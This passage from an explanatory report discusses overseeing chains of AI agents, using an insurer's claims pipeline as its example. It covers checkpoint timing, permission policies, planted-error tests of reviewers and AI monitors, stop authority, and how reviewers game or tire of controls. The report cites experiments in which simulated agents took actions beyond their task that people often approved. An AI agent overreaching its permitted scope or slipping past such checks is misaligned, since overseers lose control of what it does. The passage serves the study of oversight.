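Shi and DiFranzo want the checkpoint immediately before the step that is hard to reverse, and want it to show exactly what will change. They warn that a review at the end of a coding task comes too late if a command has already exposed a password. For the insurer, the checkpoint belongs before the money is released, because a payment to a fraudster is harder to correct than a letter that states the wrong reason. Holding every payment for a day would give reviewers time to act, but would make 2,000 customers wait.

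A well-placed checkpoint can still fail if the person there approves an action that should be blocked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action such as spending money.

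The standing rules cut prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once the researcher included setup time. They also blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approving every action did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. By these figures, the group with rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreach, while the group that approved every action blocked about 60 percent. The experiment involved an agent, but it compared ways of giving permission rather than the timing of checkpoints.

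### Forming a view before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. A claims reviewer would work out the payment from the invoice and the policy, and only then see the chain's figure of $1,150. This prevents anchoring and leaves a record of how often reviewers' judgements differ from the chain's output.

The evidence comes mainly from older systems that recommend a decision to a person. Shi and DiFranzo cite research on such systems by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), and conclude that interruptions help only if they make people think instead of just clicking through. It's uncertain whether this carries over to agents. It seems plausible for a short claim, but a reviewer can't easily form an independent view of a task that took an agent three hundred steps.

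At thirty claims per eight-hour day, an assessor using this method would spend 16 minutes on each claim, compared with ten minutes for an ordinary check. Using it on the daily sample would raise the sample's cost from $2,000 to $3,200, so the insurer might reserve the method for large claims.

### Keeping reviewers alert, skilled and able to act

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, moving reviewers between tasks, and alternating work with and without AI. They draw on earlier research about fatigue and automation, and don't report an experiment on rotating people who oversee agents. Results from Dissanayake and colleagues hint that alertness may fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed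 in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, seeing one obvious error won't keep reviewers careful for the rest of the day.

Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills people need to check its work. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest reserving some decisions for people. In the coding experiment, self-described beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results suggest that skill in the work itself matters more than experience with the tool, but they don't show that practice would restore a lost skill.

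If each of the insurer's five assessors spent one day a week settling claims unaided, they would handle 150 of the week's 10,000 claims. The insurer would lose a fifth of its reviewing time but get 150 decisions that the chain hadn't influenced, which it could compare with what the chain would have paid.

Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues list the powers to stop an agent, pause the workflow, withdraw access to tools, undo actions that haven't taken effect, and switch to manual work. They don't report an experiment on stopping authority, but the insurer can test its own with a drill in which it plants an error serious enough to justify stopping the chain, then measures how long it takes for the last agent to stop. A chain running around the clock handles about 170 claims in two hours, so a reviewer who needs three signatures may stop it too late.

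Stopping the pipeline also slows claims handling, since the five assessors could settle only 150 claims a day by hand. A reviewer who expects blame for a needless stop will hesitate. Mitchell and colleagues advise organisations to reward careful oversight, drop output targets that discourage it, and choose reviewers who don't benefit when the work is approved.

### Surveillance, gaming and friction

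Measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An insurer could use planted errors to decide whom to promote or dismiss. This would be unfair as well as intrusive, because 40 planted errors shared among five reviewers leave only eight each, too few to judge individuals. If a reviewer catches two of eight, the 95 percent interval for their detection rate runs from 7 to 59 percent, which is too wide to distinguish them from nearly any other reviewer. The insurer can reduce the problem by reporting results only for the team and agreeing with staff in advance how it will use them.

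Mitchell and colleagues also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors by their style while paying no more attention to real ones. A manager who has to report a good detection rate can ask for errors that are easier to find. It therefore helps if someone outside the department writes the errors, changes the types often and includes mistakes the chain has actually made. Even then, reviewers know they are being tested and may catch more errors than they would in an ordinary week.

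People may also dislike the controls. According to Mitchell and colleagues, early evidence suggests that users prefer systems that don't push them to rely on AI less. Passi and Singh point out that companies sell agents by promising seamless work, while oversight needs deliberate interruptions. A software vendor that adds interruptions may lose customers to one that doesn't. The insurer can require its staff to use the controls, but it can't make them think about each prompt, and staff who find a prompt pointless will soon learn the fastest way past it.

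### Letting AI systems watch the agents

The evidence is mixed on whether AI monitors better than people do. Software can read all 2,000 claims, doesn't get tired and has no privacy to lose. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people refused. In Yan's experiment, however, the automated reviewer blocked about 6 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve each action.

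The main objection, as with automated checks inside the chain, is that a monitor can share the flaws of the agents it watches. Litvak found that AI reviewers' mistakes only partly overlapped. The best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Combining different monitors, like mixing models within a chain, can therefore be worthwhile. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, and the combined systems would raise every false alarm that any one of them raised.

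A human reviewer who reads only the agent's summary has no more evidence than a model that reads the same summary. Shi and DiFranzo want organisations to state who or what checks the work, what evidence the checker uses, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens when a check fails.

The insurer can also run the planted-error test on its AI monitor, with many omissions among the errors. This is cheaper than testing people, so the insurer could use thousands of errors instead of 40 and repeat the test after every model update. If the monitor and the reviewers receive the same errors, the insurer also learns which errors both miss.

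### Using fewer agents

The controls so far leave the chain unchanged, but the insurer could also make it easier to see by removing agents. A web form could replace the intake agent, a database query could replace the policy lookup agent, and a template could replace the letter agent. Only extraction and assessment would still need a language model. This would reduce the daily totals from 10,000 agent runs and 8,000 handoffs between agents to 4,000 runs and 2,000 handoffs.

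All four tests would become simpler. Reviewers would have less to reconstruct, and testers would have one handoff between agents to damage instead of four. The fixed steps would always give the same output for the same input, so an investigator could rerun them to see what had happened.

Zhou and colleagues' results indirectly support changing the structure before the model. In matched runs with planted faults, adding the direct route for evidence rescued 19.3 to 27 percent of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5 percent. But their comparison didn't include chains with fewer agents or fixed workflows, and the direct route adds a connection instead of removing one.

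The insurer would also give up some flexibility. A long email describing an accident doesn't fit a web form, and a template can't explain an unusual decision. Fixed steps can also be wrong, such as a query that returns an outdated policy every time. The insurer could send unusual claims to assessors, which would cost more per claim but give the assessors the regular practice they need.
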